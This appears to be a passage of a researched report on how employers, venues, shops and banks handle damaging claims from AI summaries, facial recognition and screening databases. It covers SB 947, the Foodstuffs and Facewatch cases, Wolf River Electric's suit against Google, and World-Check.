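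California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version in 2025. Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, if an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the data the system used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision. As the legislature passed it, the law also covers independent contractors and lets workers sue.

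SB 947 would not have helped Lopez when she applied, because it covers firing and discipline rather than hiring. It may also work better for performance scores than for accusations about conduct outside work. A personnel file can show whether a low productivity score is plausible, but it usually can't show whether an employee has a conviction in another county, so a reviewer who finds nothing about fraud in a good worker's file learns very little. To check such a claim, the reviewer should get the court record.

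Colorado has also passed a statute on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Handling a damaging summary about a candidate

Suppose the recruiter in Lopez's case tells a manager about the chatbot's answer before anyone has rejected her. The manager first needs to know whether the employer may consider a conviction at this stage. In California, the employer would usually have to wait until it had made a conditional offer. The manager should also ask whether the accusation matters for the job. A fraud conviction clearly matters for a bookkeeper, but an old charge of trespassing at a protest probably doesn't, in which case the manager has no reason to investigate it.

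If the accusation does matter, the employer should save the AI's answer, follow its links to the court record, and compare the identifying details with Lopez's. In this case, her date of birth would show whether the record is about her. The employer should collect the date only for this purpose and keep it from the people choosing between candidates, because it also reveals her age.

When the details are incomplete, the employer can order a background report after giving Lopez the disclosure and getting her written permission. Unlike the chatbot's summary, which is unregulated, the report comes from a vendor that has a duty of accuracy and must investigate disputes. The employer shouldn't include the chatbot's answer with the order, since that could lead the vendor to look for a match. The employer should also ask which identifiers the vendor compared, because the vendor may have made the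 same mistake as the chatbot.

If the accusation could still affect the decision, the employer should show Lopez the evidence and give her time to answer, whether or not the FCRA applies. A single procedure for every source is easier for staff to follow than one that depends on whether a supplier is legally a reporting agency. If she disputes a report, the employer should wait for the vendor's answer or settle the dispute itself. Waiting for the vendor would have delayed Lopez's hire by 11 days. If the job can't stay empty that long, a manager can call the court office and ask for the convicted woman's date of birth or middle name.

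Once the employer knows the conviction belongs to someone else, it should remove the accusation from the material interviewers see. Ideally, someone who never read it should make the hiring decision, since people in experiments tended to follow AI recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The employer should keep a restricted copy with a note of what it found, so that another recruiter who later gets the same AI answer doesn't have to repeat the check. It should also tell Lopez about the error.

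If the conviction is hers, the employer should consider how long ago it was, what she did, and whether the job would give her a similar opportunity to offend. The employer could reasonably refuse to let her handle its accounts and still consider her for a job that doesn't involve handling money.

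## Venue decisions: bookings and entry

A concert hall that reads something alarming about a performer can usually wait for an official record, but a shop guard whose phone shows that a customer matches a suspected thief has to rely on whoever set up the system and chose the faces on its watchlist.

### Vetting a performer or speaker

Most bookings don't need a criminal record check. An organiser has little reason to ask about convictions if a singer will perform for an hour and leave, but very good reason if a musician will teach children alone in a classroom. It's best to settle what the booking requires before anyone searches the performer's name, and to put one person in charge. If five committee members run separate searches, each may assume that another has opened the links.

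Only the police can search Canada's national sex offender registry, so an organiser there has to ask the court office about the conviction. Police forces sometimes publish warnings about offenders they consider dangerous, but most offenders never appear in one, so finding no warning proves little.

The organiser can also ask the performer for a police check. An ordinary Canadian *criminal record check* compares a name and date of birth with police records, and fingerprints can distinguish two people who share both. A *vulnerable sector check* also looks for pardoned sexual offences. Police will run one only with the person's consent, and only for a role of trust or authority over children or vulnerable adults. MacIsaac's concert probably wouldn't have qualified, but a week of fiddle lessons for children might have. Results can take weeks, so the organiser should ask for the check when making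 the booking.

Anyone can search US sex offender registries online, so a claim is easy to check, but a search can easily turn up someone else with the same name. In England and Wales the register is closed to the public, but a performer can order a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service, a government body, listing convictions that the law doesn't yet treat as spent. A certificate from one country may leave out convictions in another, which matters for musicians who tour.

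Accusations against speakers are often about what they said, so the best source is the full recording or the original article. An AI system can also confuse people with their subject matter. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. If the words are genuine, the venue has to judge the speaker's opinions, which no record check can settle, and it may also need a lawyer. In 2022 a Scottish court awarded the Billy Graham Evangelistic Association about £97,000 because a Glasgow arena had cancelled its event over religious views.

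### Before cancelling a booking

The organiser should first call the performer, directly or through an agent, and then the court office. The next step is to ask the people who complained where they read the accusation, since twenty complaints may all come from one search result. It's also worth speaking to the insurer and a lawyer before announcing anything. Calling other venues to ask what they have heard is riskier, because it spreads the accusation and could be defamatory.

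The contract can make these calls compulsory. Many performance contracts contain a *morals clause*, which lets one side withdraw if the other's conduct would damage its reputation. A clause that covers any allegation the venue considers harmful would let it cancel over a false AI summary and pay nothing. A performer could reasonably ask for a clause that requires the venue to send the claim and its source in writing, allow 48 hours for a reply, and then follow terms like these:

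| Result of the check | Concert | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false or about someone else | Goes ahead | Full fee, even if the venue still cancels |
| An official record confirms a conviction that matters for the booking | The venue may cancel | None, if the performer hid it when asked |
| The claim is still unproved | The venue may postpone, add supervision or cancel | An agreed share, such as half, if it cancels |

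The last row is the hardest to negotiate. Having to pay half the fee gives the venue a reason to finish the check, but still lets it cancel if it is seriously worried. The contract should also require the venue to correct any false statement it has made about the cancellation. The contract should not require performers to promise that no allegation against them exists, because nobody can know what an AI system will write about them.

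### From the camera to the alert

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand company whose franchise has more than 300 supermarkets, uses face matching in some of them. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the process in detail.

A camera films everyone who walks in. Software turns each face into a *biometric template*, a set of numbers describing it, and compares this with the templates on a *watchlist*. Staff build the list from security footage of people they reasonably believe have been violent or abusive, damaged property, stolen expensive goods or helped someone who did. Each comparison produces a *similarity score*. If the score reaches the *threshold*, which is 93% at Foodstuffs, the software sends an alert. Two trained employees then compare the images, and they respond only if both agree that the faces match. If a face matches nobody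 on the list, the software deletes it within 60 seconds.

A score of 93% measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that the shopper is the person on the list. That chance also depends on how many listed people come in, which is the same base-rate problem as with fraud flags, and on how long the list is. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons and the list has 2,000 faces, it will wrongly flag about one visitor in 5,000. Doubling the list would roughly double the number of wrong alerts.

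Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits, 50 of them by people on its watchlist. These invented figures show what might happen as it raises the threshold:

| Threshold | Listed visitors caught | Listed visitors missed | Wrong alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 60 | 43% |
| 93% | 38 | 12 | 20 | 66% |
| 96% | 25 | 25 | 3 | 89% |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 93% prevents 40 wrong alerts but misses seven more listed visitors. If those seven have attacked staff with knives, the shop might sensibly keep the lower threshold and have employees check the photographs to dismiss wrong alerts. If they have only shoplifted, the higher threshold is probably better.

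In a British police trial of facial recognition at a cautious setting, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, and wrong identifications were extremely rare. It was more likely to identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, so a single threshold can affect groups differently.

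### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs tested its facial recognition system in 25 supermarkets between 8 February and 7 September 2024. *FRT Inquiry* (2025), by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, found that the system scanned nearly 226 million faces, counting repeat scans of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these alerts (69%) as matches.

That leaves 534 unconfirmed alerts, which is only one for every 423,000 faces scanned but almost a third of all alerts. Some may have been correct matches that staff couldn't verify, but a share that high is a strong reason to check an alert before approaching anyone.

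The check sometimes failed. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave. Two employees at a Rotorua supermarket told one of the nine, Te Ani Solomon, that she was banned from the store. She told the Rotorua Daily Post that she had shown them three forms of ID and that they had trusted the technology over her. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, attributes one serious misidentification partly to a poor-quality image.

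Nine is probably a minimum. The inquiry report, as Sagen quotes it, estimates that in up to 13 cases staff skipped the two-person check or later discovered that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the records don't make clear whether the person matched, whether staff approached them, or both. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures. Many of the 104 may have been correct matches with careless notes, but the records are too poor to calculate a reliable error rate.

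The most useful error rate would be mistakes per time staff approach a shopper, since an alert that staff dismiss does the shopper little harm. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* used Foodstuffs' early figures to find five mistaken identities in 875 approaches, or one in 175. Foodstuffs had counted only one of the five as a misidentification and compared it with the total number of alerts, which made the error rate look ten times lower.

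The Commissioner, Michael Webster, concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the stores raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, didn't share watchlists, and kept children and vulnerable people off them. But Webster wasn't fully confident that software developed overseas was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, so he said human checks were essential. Foodstuffs has since raised the threshold to 93%, and two employees must approve each new watchlist entry.

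Foodstuffs blamed human error for all nine misidentifications. Solomon rejects that explanation and has taken a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Under the store's rules, a person always makes the final decision, so almost any wrongful approach involves human error. But without the alert, the employees might have had no reason to approach Solomon. The trial's evaluator thought face matching most likely increased the number of people falsely approached, according to the inquiry report as quoted by Sagen.

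### British shoppers and Facewatch

Facewatch supplies face-matching software to British retailers including Sainsbury's, B&M and Home Bargains. In recent cases, customers have lost their shopping even when the software worked as intended.

In January 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London ordered Warren Rajah to leave. They had confused him with an offender on Facewatch's watchlist who was in the shop at the same time, according to The Independent. Rajah wasn't on the watchlist, but he had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to find that out. In August, managers at another Sainsbury's refused to serve Matt Arnold, who had already scanned his shopping and loyalty card. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* quotes Facewatch as saying it had sent a correct alert and the shop had mishandled it.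 Sainsbury's paused the store's alerts while it investigated.

Byron Long's case was different because the watchlist entry was wrong. In April 2025, a B&M shop in Cardiff accused him of having stolen on an earlier visit. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that security footage showed he had paid for the items, £7 worth of cat treats. *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, had to leave a Home Bargains after somebody wrongly connected him with a theft. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped either man, because the software matched his face correctly to an entry based on a false accusation.

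The facial recognition company Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%, but the figure is hard to interpret. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) says the company has sent more than 50,000 alerts. If 0.02% of those were wrong, about ten would be false. If 0.02% of all visitors trigger a false alert, a million visits would produce 200. Under either reading, the figure leaves out people put on the watchlist because of a false accusation and customers whom staff approach by mistake. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) says that 21 wrongly flagged people contacted the campaign group in a year, but many others may not have. It also cites a former security guard who said shops had listed innocent people for malicious reasons.

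Facewatch shares its lists between shops, so a false entry can spread. The SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) summarises a 2022 complaint that described lists shared within a radius of eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. At Foodstuffs, a mistaken entry can get someone stopped at only one supermarket. Sharing helps shops recognise a thief who moves from one to the next, but it can also exclude an innocent person from much of a town.

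### Rite Aid and the Reno casino

The US drugstore chain Rite Aid used face matching with very few safeguards. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had used it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, encouraged staff to list as many people as possible, and relied on blurry pictures. This led to thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, the software raised more than 900 alerts for one listed person in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles, and the company should have realized that most of them were wrong.

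Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot it had ended years earlier. It agreed to a five-year ban on using face matching for security and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, but paid no fine. The ban has little practical effect now, since Rite Aid went bankrupt again and closed its last shops in October 2025. The FTC didn't charge the companies that supplied the technology. A year after the Rite Aid case, the FTC acted against another supplier, IntelliVision, but it alleged that the company had misled customers about accuracy and bias, and the case didn't concern anyone's removal from a shop.

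A false match can also lead to an arrest. In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger had identification in his own name, but Officer Richard Jager decided it was probably fake and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed his identity.

Killinger sued. The casino settled before trial, and in March 2026 a federal judge let Killinger add the city as a defendant over its training of officers, according to Biometric Update. Jager testified that police practice was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. After taking a course on the technology, he said he wouldn't make the same decision again. The casino's mistake did much more harm because the police treated its match as proof.

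Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reports that Facewatch plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a British shop. That could help staff facing a violent offender, but it would leave them almost no time to check the match before the alert goes out.

So far, the consequences have fallen mostly on venues:

| Case | Consequences for the venue | Consequences for the technology supplier |
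|---|---|---|
| Foodstuffs | The Commissioner found the trial lawful, but Solomon brought a discrimination claim | No finding against Vix Vizion, which supplied the software |
| Rite Aid | Five-year ban | The FTC didn't charge the suppliers |
| Facewatch removals | Apologies and, in several cases, a voucher | Complaints to the regulator, but no known penalty |
| Reno | The casino settled, and the claim against the police continued | No reported claim |

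Facewatch is unusual because it runs the shared database as well as supplying the software. A supplier has much less control over who is listed when its customers write their own watchlists, as Foodstuffs stores do. In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Facewatch that it had broken data-protection law in eight ways, according to SmarterArticles. The ICO closed the case in 2023 without a fine, after Facewatch made changes. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* reports that Big Brother Watch then accused Facewatch of misrepresenting the result as an endorsement.

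### The venues' case and the Australian rulings

Shops have good reasons to want help dealing with crime. LBC cites a British Retail Consortium figure of 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day. In New Zealand, incidents involving weapons at Woolworths supermarkets have risen 360% in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). The chain began its own trial of facial recognition in two Auckland stores in December. Foodstuffs North Island says repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded crime in its stores with face matching between 2023 and 2025. Guards can't remember every offender or recognise those they have never met, and police have told the stores that they don't attend thefts of less than NZ$1,000.

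The evidence that face matching reduces harm is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Foodstuffs' evaluator estimated that serious harm fell by 16% during the trial, or about 115 incidents. By July 2026 it estimated 369 fewer incidents since the start, with a 13% fall in serious harm and a 23% fall in shoplifting. Foodstuffs paid the evaluator, and Sagen points out that some comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, which forced a change of method. Biometric Update reports that Sainsbury's claims a 46% fall in theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour. Some of that fall might have happened anyway if Sainsbury's chose stores during an unusually bad period.

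Australian law now gives retailers some room to argue for checking customers' faces without their consent. Between 2018 and 2021 Bunnings, a hardware chain, compared the faces of people entering 62 stores with a database of people it considered high-risk. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that this was unlawful, but on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the main part of that decision. Gadens, a law firm, explains that Bunnings didn't need consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft.

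The tribunal still found that Bunnings hadn't properly told customers about the cameras and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to the Australian privacy regulator, OAIC. Hitachi had supplied the technology, but iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reports that the order to notify customers was directed at Bunnings. The regulator considered an appeal, but its later guidance for retailers adopted the tribunal's findings, while still describing the legal bar as high.

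Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, worries that the ruling will encourage widespread use of facial recognition in shops. Some expansion is already happening. Coles and Woolworths were running trials in Australia by September, according to Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). Bunnings uses face matching in 32 stores in New Zealand's North Island, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026).

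In September 2025 the Privacy Commissioner found that Kmart had broken the law by scanning everyone who entered 28 Australian stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch refund fraud. Kmart said it was considering an appeal. The Bunnings decision doesn't justify every use of scanning, and it may not help Kmart much, since false refund claims are a weaker reason to scan every customer than attacks on staff.

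Even an accurate match can lead to an unfair exclusion if the list has a bad purpose. In 2022 staff at Radio City Music Hall in New York removed Kelly Conlon, a lawyer who was accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show, after face-matching software correctly identified her. Her law firm was suing a company in the same group as the venue, although she wasn't working on the case.

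### Responding to an alert

What staff should do about an alert depends on why the person is on the list. If the entry is for shoplifting, an employee can watch the customer for a few minutes. A mistake does the customer very little harm, and a real thief is much less likely to steal with someone standing nearby. If the entry is for a knife attack, staff may need to act at once, but two of them should still compare the faces first. They should also confirm that they are walking towards the person in the alert, a check that would have prevented the mistake with Rajah.

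A driving licence often can't show that a customer isn't the person on a watchlist, because many entries have no name, only a photograph and a description of the incident. The original footage is more useful, as it was for Long, and so is a receipt or loyalty-card record from the day of the alleged theft. A manager on duty should be able to look at that evidence while the customer waits somewhere private. If the shop has deleted the footage and has no other evidence of the incident, it should delete the entry too, because neither its staff nor the customer can check it any more.

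Anyone asked to leave should receive written notice of the date and nature of the alleged incident, with the name of a person who can correct the entry. According to SmarterArticles, Clayton called the number on a Facewatch poster and heard a recording telling him to send an email.

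## Supplier and business-partner decisions

A customer who drops a supplier over an AI claim rarely has to say why, so the supplier may notice only fewer orders. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, learned why customers had cancelled because its sales staff asked them.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Four friends founded the company in 2014, and it grew into Minnesota's largest solar contractor. In late 2024, an unusual number of customers cancelled, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, another New York Times reprint. The customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, but the attorney general had never sued it.

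Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, dates the discovery of the false text to about 2 September 2024. A search for the company's name and the word "lawsuit" produced an AI Overview stating that the firm was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The overview also included accusations that the firm had misled customers about savings, pressured them to sign, and hidden fees.

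It cited four pages. The attorney general's announcement of a lawsuit and a KROC News report about it were both from April 2022. The announcement listed ten solar-related parties, and neither page mentioned Wolf River. The third page was a Minnesota Star Tribune article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees, and the fourth was a customer's review on Angie's List. The complaint says neither of these reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, but it doesn't rule out that they mentioned the company. Google's model probably combined a real lawsuit against other solar firms with pages about Wolf River. Such mix-ups usually involve a shared name, but here the same trade and state seem to have been enough.

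According to the results of another search, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022. According to a third, he had sued it in March 2024 along with several lenders, although Wolf River makes no loans. Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. Most of them probably stopped at the first answer, though anyone who tried both searches might have noticed that the dates didn't agree.

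The complaint describes these losses, all within nine days in March 2025:

| Date | Lost business | What the customer did |
|---|---:|---|
| 3 March | $39,680 | Cancelled, mentioning lawsuits he had seen on Google |
| 4 March | $26,400 | Turned down a proposal after looking the company up |
| 5 March | $150,000 | Raised the accusations with the company, then cancelled although the chief executive said they were false |
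| 11 March | $174,044 | A non-profit organisation ended a solar project and a lighting project, citing several lawsuits |

The claim also spread beyond Google. A Reddit user repeated it in February 2025, and the chief executive told The New York Times that competitors brought it up with potential clients. Some overviews recommended contacting the attorney general's office, and several customers filed complaints there. Wolf River blames Google for those complaints, though some of the customers may have had other grievances. Someone checking the claim in the spring of 2025 could have read the Reddit post and heard the same thing from a rival's salesperson, and both would have seemed to confirm it.

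The four losses add up to about $390,000, far less than Wolf River is seeking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The deals in the table amount to less than 2% of the 2024 figure and fell through a year later. To recover anything close to the larger sums, the company will probably have to show that many customers who gave no reason also left because of the overviews. Even so, several legal experts told The New York Times that the case looked particularly strong, partly because few people can document any specific loss from a false AI statement.

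Google denied the defamation allegations. *Solar Company Sues Google for Giving Damaging Information in AI Overviews* quotes Google's statement that most AI Overviews are accurate and that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem. But The Star reports that a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced the false claim in November 2025, more than a year after its discovery.

The company had sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court in June, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline to move it. No later ruling has come to light, so whether Google defamed the company remains undecided. A German court has already held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

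### What a customer can be expected to check

A householder about to spend $40,000 on solar panels could have taken a minute or two to open the KROC article and read the names of the companies in the lawsuit. But householders have no general duty to be fair to contractors they haven't hired, and many have never needed to find out who the defendants in a lawsuit are.

Walking away can also be sensible for the customer. Suppose a rival's quote is $1,000 higher, and hiring a dishonest installer would cost the customer $15,000. Switching is then the better choice if the accusation has more than about a 7% chance of being true (1,000 / 15,000). A bare denial from the chief executive probably won't lower the customer's estimate below 7%, but a link to the attorney general's list of defendants might.

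An organisation that buys regularly should do more. It has staff who can call the attorney general's office, its orders are larger, and other buyers may follow its lead. The non-profit accounted for about 45% of the lost business in the table, and a phone call would have cost it almost nothing. (If volunteers run it, it may not have been much better placed than a householder.)

### How companies screen suppliers and clients

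Banks and large buyers usually start by running a firm's legal name, registration number, directors and owners through screening software, rather than with a search page.

The software first compares them with *sanctions lists*, official lists of people and firms with whom the law forbids or restricts business. Matching by name alone causes the same trouble here as it did for Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership. The lists can also omit firms that are blocked. Under US rules, a company counts as blocked if blocked people together own at least half of it, even if the company itself isn't listed, so a buyer also needs ownership records.

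*Adverse-media screening* is a search for news that connects the firm with crime or misconduct. Older tools look for the firm's name near words such as "fraud", and an analyst reads the results. These tools can easily flag a director whom a reporter interviewed as the victim of a fraud. In newer tools, a language model reads the articles and summarises them. A good model can tell the victim from the culprit and save the analyst from reading many copies of the same news-agency story. It can also make any of the errors that occur in AI Overviews, and an analyst who reads only the summary is unlikely to catch them.

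Many tools then turn the results into a risk score, often adding points for the firm's country or industry. An analyst dismisses the alert or passes it to a manager, who decides whether to accept the firm, refuse it, or close its account.

A false allegation can become harder to recognise at every stage. Imagine two unconnected companies called Harbour Metals, one in Hull and one in Cork, and a buyer who is screening the one in Cork:

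| Stage | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| News article | Police in Hull questioned a director of Harbour Metals, aged 52, and released him |
| AI summary | Harbour Metals has links to a fraud investigation |
| Risk score | 78 out of 100 |
| Manager's list | High-risk supplier |

The summary omits the city and age given in the article, either of which could clear the firm in Cork. A manager who sees only the score can't even tell that the alleged problem is fraud. The easiest improvement is probably to keep the original article attached to the file until someone decides.

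### World-Check and the Finsbury Park Mosque

Many institutions buy ready-made profiles instead of doing all this research themselves. One of the best-known sources is World-Check, a database that helps banks and businesses follow rules on money laundering, corruption and terrorist financing. Its owner, LSEG, says it has hundreds of specialist researchers and analysts. The Brett Wilson Media Law Blog (2017) reported that World-Check held more than 2.5 million profiles and was adding 25,000 a month. People compiled these profiles, so errors in them don't necessarily come from AI, but a false AI summary in a shared database would reach buyers in the same way.

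The Finsbury Park Mosque in north London was notorious under the preacher Abu Hamza, but new trustees took over in 2005. Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017) records that World-Check nevertheless carried a profile alleging grounds to suspect the mosque of continued connections to terrorism. HSBC closed the mosque's account, and other banks turned it away until a Qatari bank accepted it. The chairman didn't know about the profile until the journalist Peter Oborne told him, according to the Islington Tribune's *News agency’s ‘sorry’ over Finsbury Park Mosque ‘terrorism’ allegations*.

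The mosque sued Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database. In February 2017 the company apologised at the High Court and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. The Baron's *Database giant used by banks wrongly flagged up businessman* attributes HSBC's decision to the entry. That is plausible, although banks can have several reasons for closing an account and seldom give all of them. Also in 2017, Maajid Nawaz, who founded an anti-extremism think tank, won damages because World-Check had put him in a terrorism category.

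In the later case reported by The Baron, a court heard that banks began closing a businessman's accounts within months of a new profile of him. He lost more than ten accounts in three countries, and another bank refused to serve him. These decisions probably all stemmed from one mistake, though someone looking at his history might have thought that several banks had judged him independently.

An error in a shared database can shut a firm out of every bank that relies on it. Suppose each of ten banks wrongly rejects one honest firm in a hundred. If the banks make their mistakes independently, a firm rejected by one has a 99% chance of getting an account at the next. If all ten rely on the same faulty entry, they all reject the same firm. Each bank's error rate is still 1%, so a regulator examining the banks one at a time would see no difference. *Have compliance databases gone too far?*, by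 Gherson, a law firm that advises people with profiles in these databases, warns that someone who has lost one account may struggle to open another.

Small inaccuracies can matter too. Moazzam Begg, a former Guantanamo detainee, sued Refinitiv, which then owned the database. Global Data Review's *Former Guantanamo inmate sues Refinitiv over global risk database* reports that part of his complaint was that his profile described him as "acquitted" in relation to his detention there. Nobody had charged him in connection with that detention. Although favourable, the word implies a trial, and a model summarising the profile could add a prosecution that never took place.

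LSEG says anyone may ask whether their name is in its World-Check database, and people in the UK can also use their data-protection rights to find out what it holds about them. Companies don't have these data-protection rights because the law covers only living people, as the Brett Wilson Media Law Blog pointed out in 2017. At that time, World-Check's subscribers also had to keep its contents secret. A director can still ask for their own data, which may reveal a problem with the firm, but a false entry that names only the company is harder to discover.

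The courts have given little guidance on how data-protection law applies to these databases. In April 2026 Refinitiv settled a claim by two children whom World-Check had profiled because their grandparents were Serbian politicians. It agreed to remove the profiles, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2026). Beaver (2026) notes in *Refinitiv Settles Children's World-Check Privacy Claim* that the case would have been the first trial of a data-protection claim over a database of this kind. The children's family connection was real, so checking the facts wouldn't have helped them.

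### How many alerts are wrong

Sellers of screening software often say that more than nine in ten alerts are false, but they have an interest in the figure because they usually quote it to sell a replacement for the customer's existing system. In 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed firms' sanctions controls and found some tools too sensitive and others not sensitive enough. This finding is a reason to check a tool's settings, but it doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong.

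The sellers' figure is believable because sanctioned suppliers are rare. A buyer might screen 5,000 suppliers, two of which are under sanctions. If its software catches both and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the buyer will get about 100 false alerts and two true ones, so 98% of its alerts will be wrong.

For a supplier, though, the number of false alerts that survive the analyst's review matters more. If the analyst correctly dismisses 95 of the 100 false alerts and keeps both true ones, seven suppliers are still under suspicion, and five of them have done nothing wrong. An institution that refuses all seven is wrong in most of its refusals, even though its analyst caught 95% of the false alerts. A buyer comparing tools should therefore ask for both figures, with adverse-media alerts counted separately from sanctions alerts. A sanctions list makes clear what the accusation is, but two careful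 analysts may disagree about whether a news story is adverse at all.

### Why banks refuse too many customers

Banks can face much larger fines for missing a true match than for turning away an honest business. In the US and the UK, authorities can impose civil penalties for sanctions breaches even when the firm didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person. The Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank about £29 million in 2024, partly because its software had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. The same year, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US over failures that let criminals launder money through its accounts, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

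A bank can therefore expect to save money by refusing a customer who is almost certainly innocent. Suppose a small firm's account earns the bank £300 a year, and a missed criminal would cost it £10 million in fines and repairs. Refusal is cheaper for that year if the chance of that loss is above 300 / 10,000,000, or about one in 33,000. Paying an analyst to check the firm for a few hours might use up the £300 anyway. The bank leaves out the firm's lost payroll and suppliers because it doesn't pay for them.

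Banks also get little feedback when they wrongly refuse a customer. A criminal whom a bank accepts may later turn up in an investigation, but an honest firm that it refuses just leaves, often with no right to know why, even when the law would let the bank explain. Over time, staff learn of many customers they should have refused and almost none they should have accepted.

Banks still have reason to be cautious. Money laundering funds serious crime, and the harm to its victims doesn't appear in the bank's accounts either. But refusing whole groups of customers can push them towards cash and less careful banks, where investigators see less of their activity. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has said since 2014 that banks should end relationships case by case, where they can't manage the risk.

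An ordinary manufacturer has a weaker excuse for dropping a supplier over one damaging, unproved news story, because doing so is a commercial choice. Sanctions law binds it too, so it can't buy from a blocked supplier. But it usually has no duty to look for money laundering, and no regulator will fine it for keeping a supplier despite such a story.

### Human review and the right to reasons

The US Treasury's sanctions office tells firms that find a name match to compare the full sanctions list entry with everything they know about the customer, gather more details if too many are missing, and call the office if several similarities remain. A surname alone doesn't count as a valid match. These instructions long predate current AI tools but work just as well for a language model's summary.

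The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, goes further. It lets banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties use AI in decisions about customers, but a decision to refuse a customer or close an account must involve "meaningful human intervention". The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome, except for reports of suspicion to the authorities. The rule is an improvement for companies, which can't rely on data-protection law. The résumé experiments suggest that it won't achieve much if the person intervening sees only the AI's score.

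In the UK, a bank that closes an account opened since 28 April 2026 must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation. Exceptions apply to suspected serious crime and to cases where explaining would be unlawful, so a customer wrongly flagged for terrorism may still receive neither. The rule also doesn't help a firm that can't open an account.

Account closures have also become a political issue. Donald Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion in January 2026, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, and Gherson's *De-Banking Update* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the practice in both countries. Trump's claim concerns the bank's motives, not mistaken identity. A duty to give reasons would help in both kinds of dispute, because customers who can't see the bank's file will struggle to prove either a political motive or a mistake.

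### Before dropping a supplier

How fast a buyer has to act depends on what the AI summary alleges:

| Allegation | Where to check | Precaution in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is under sanctions | The official list entry, the company register and ownership records | Make no payments or shipments |
| A regulator has sued it | The regulator's announcements and the court file | Pay no new deposits |
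| It is insolvent | The official insolvency or company register | Pay on delivery |
| Its customers are unhappy | References from recent customers | Place a small trial order |

Except for possible sanctions matches, a buyer can usually keep trading on safer terms for the few days a check takes. It could go through these steps:

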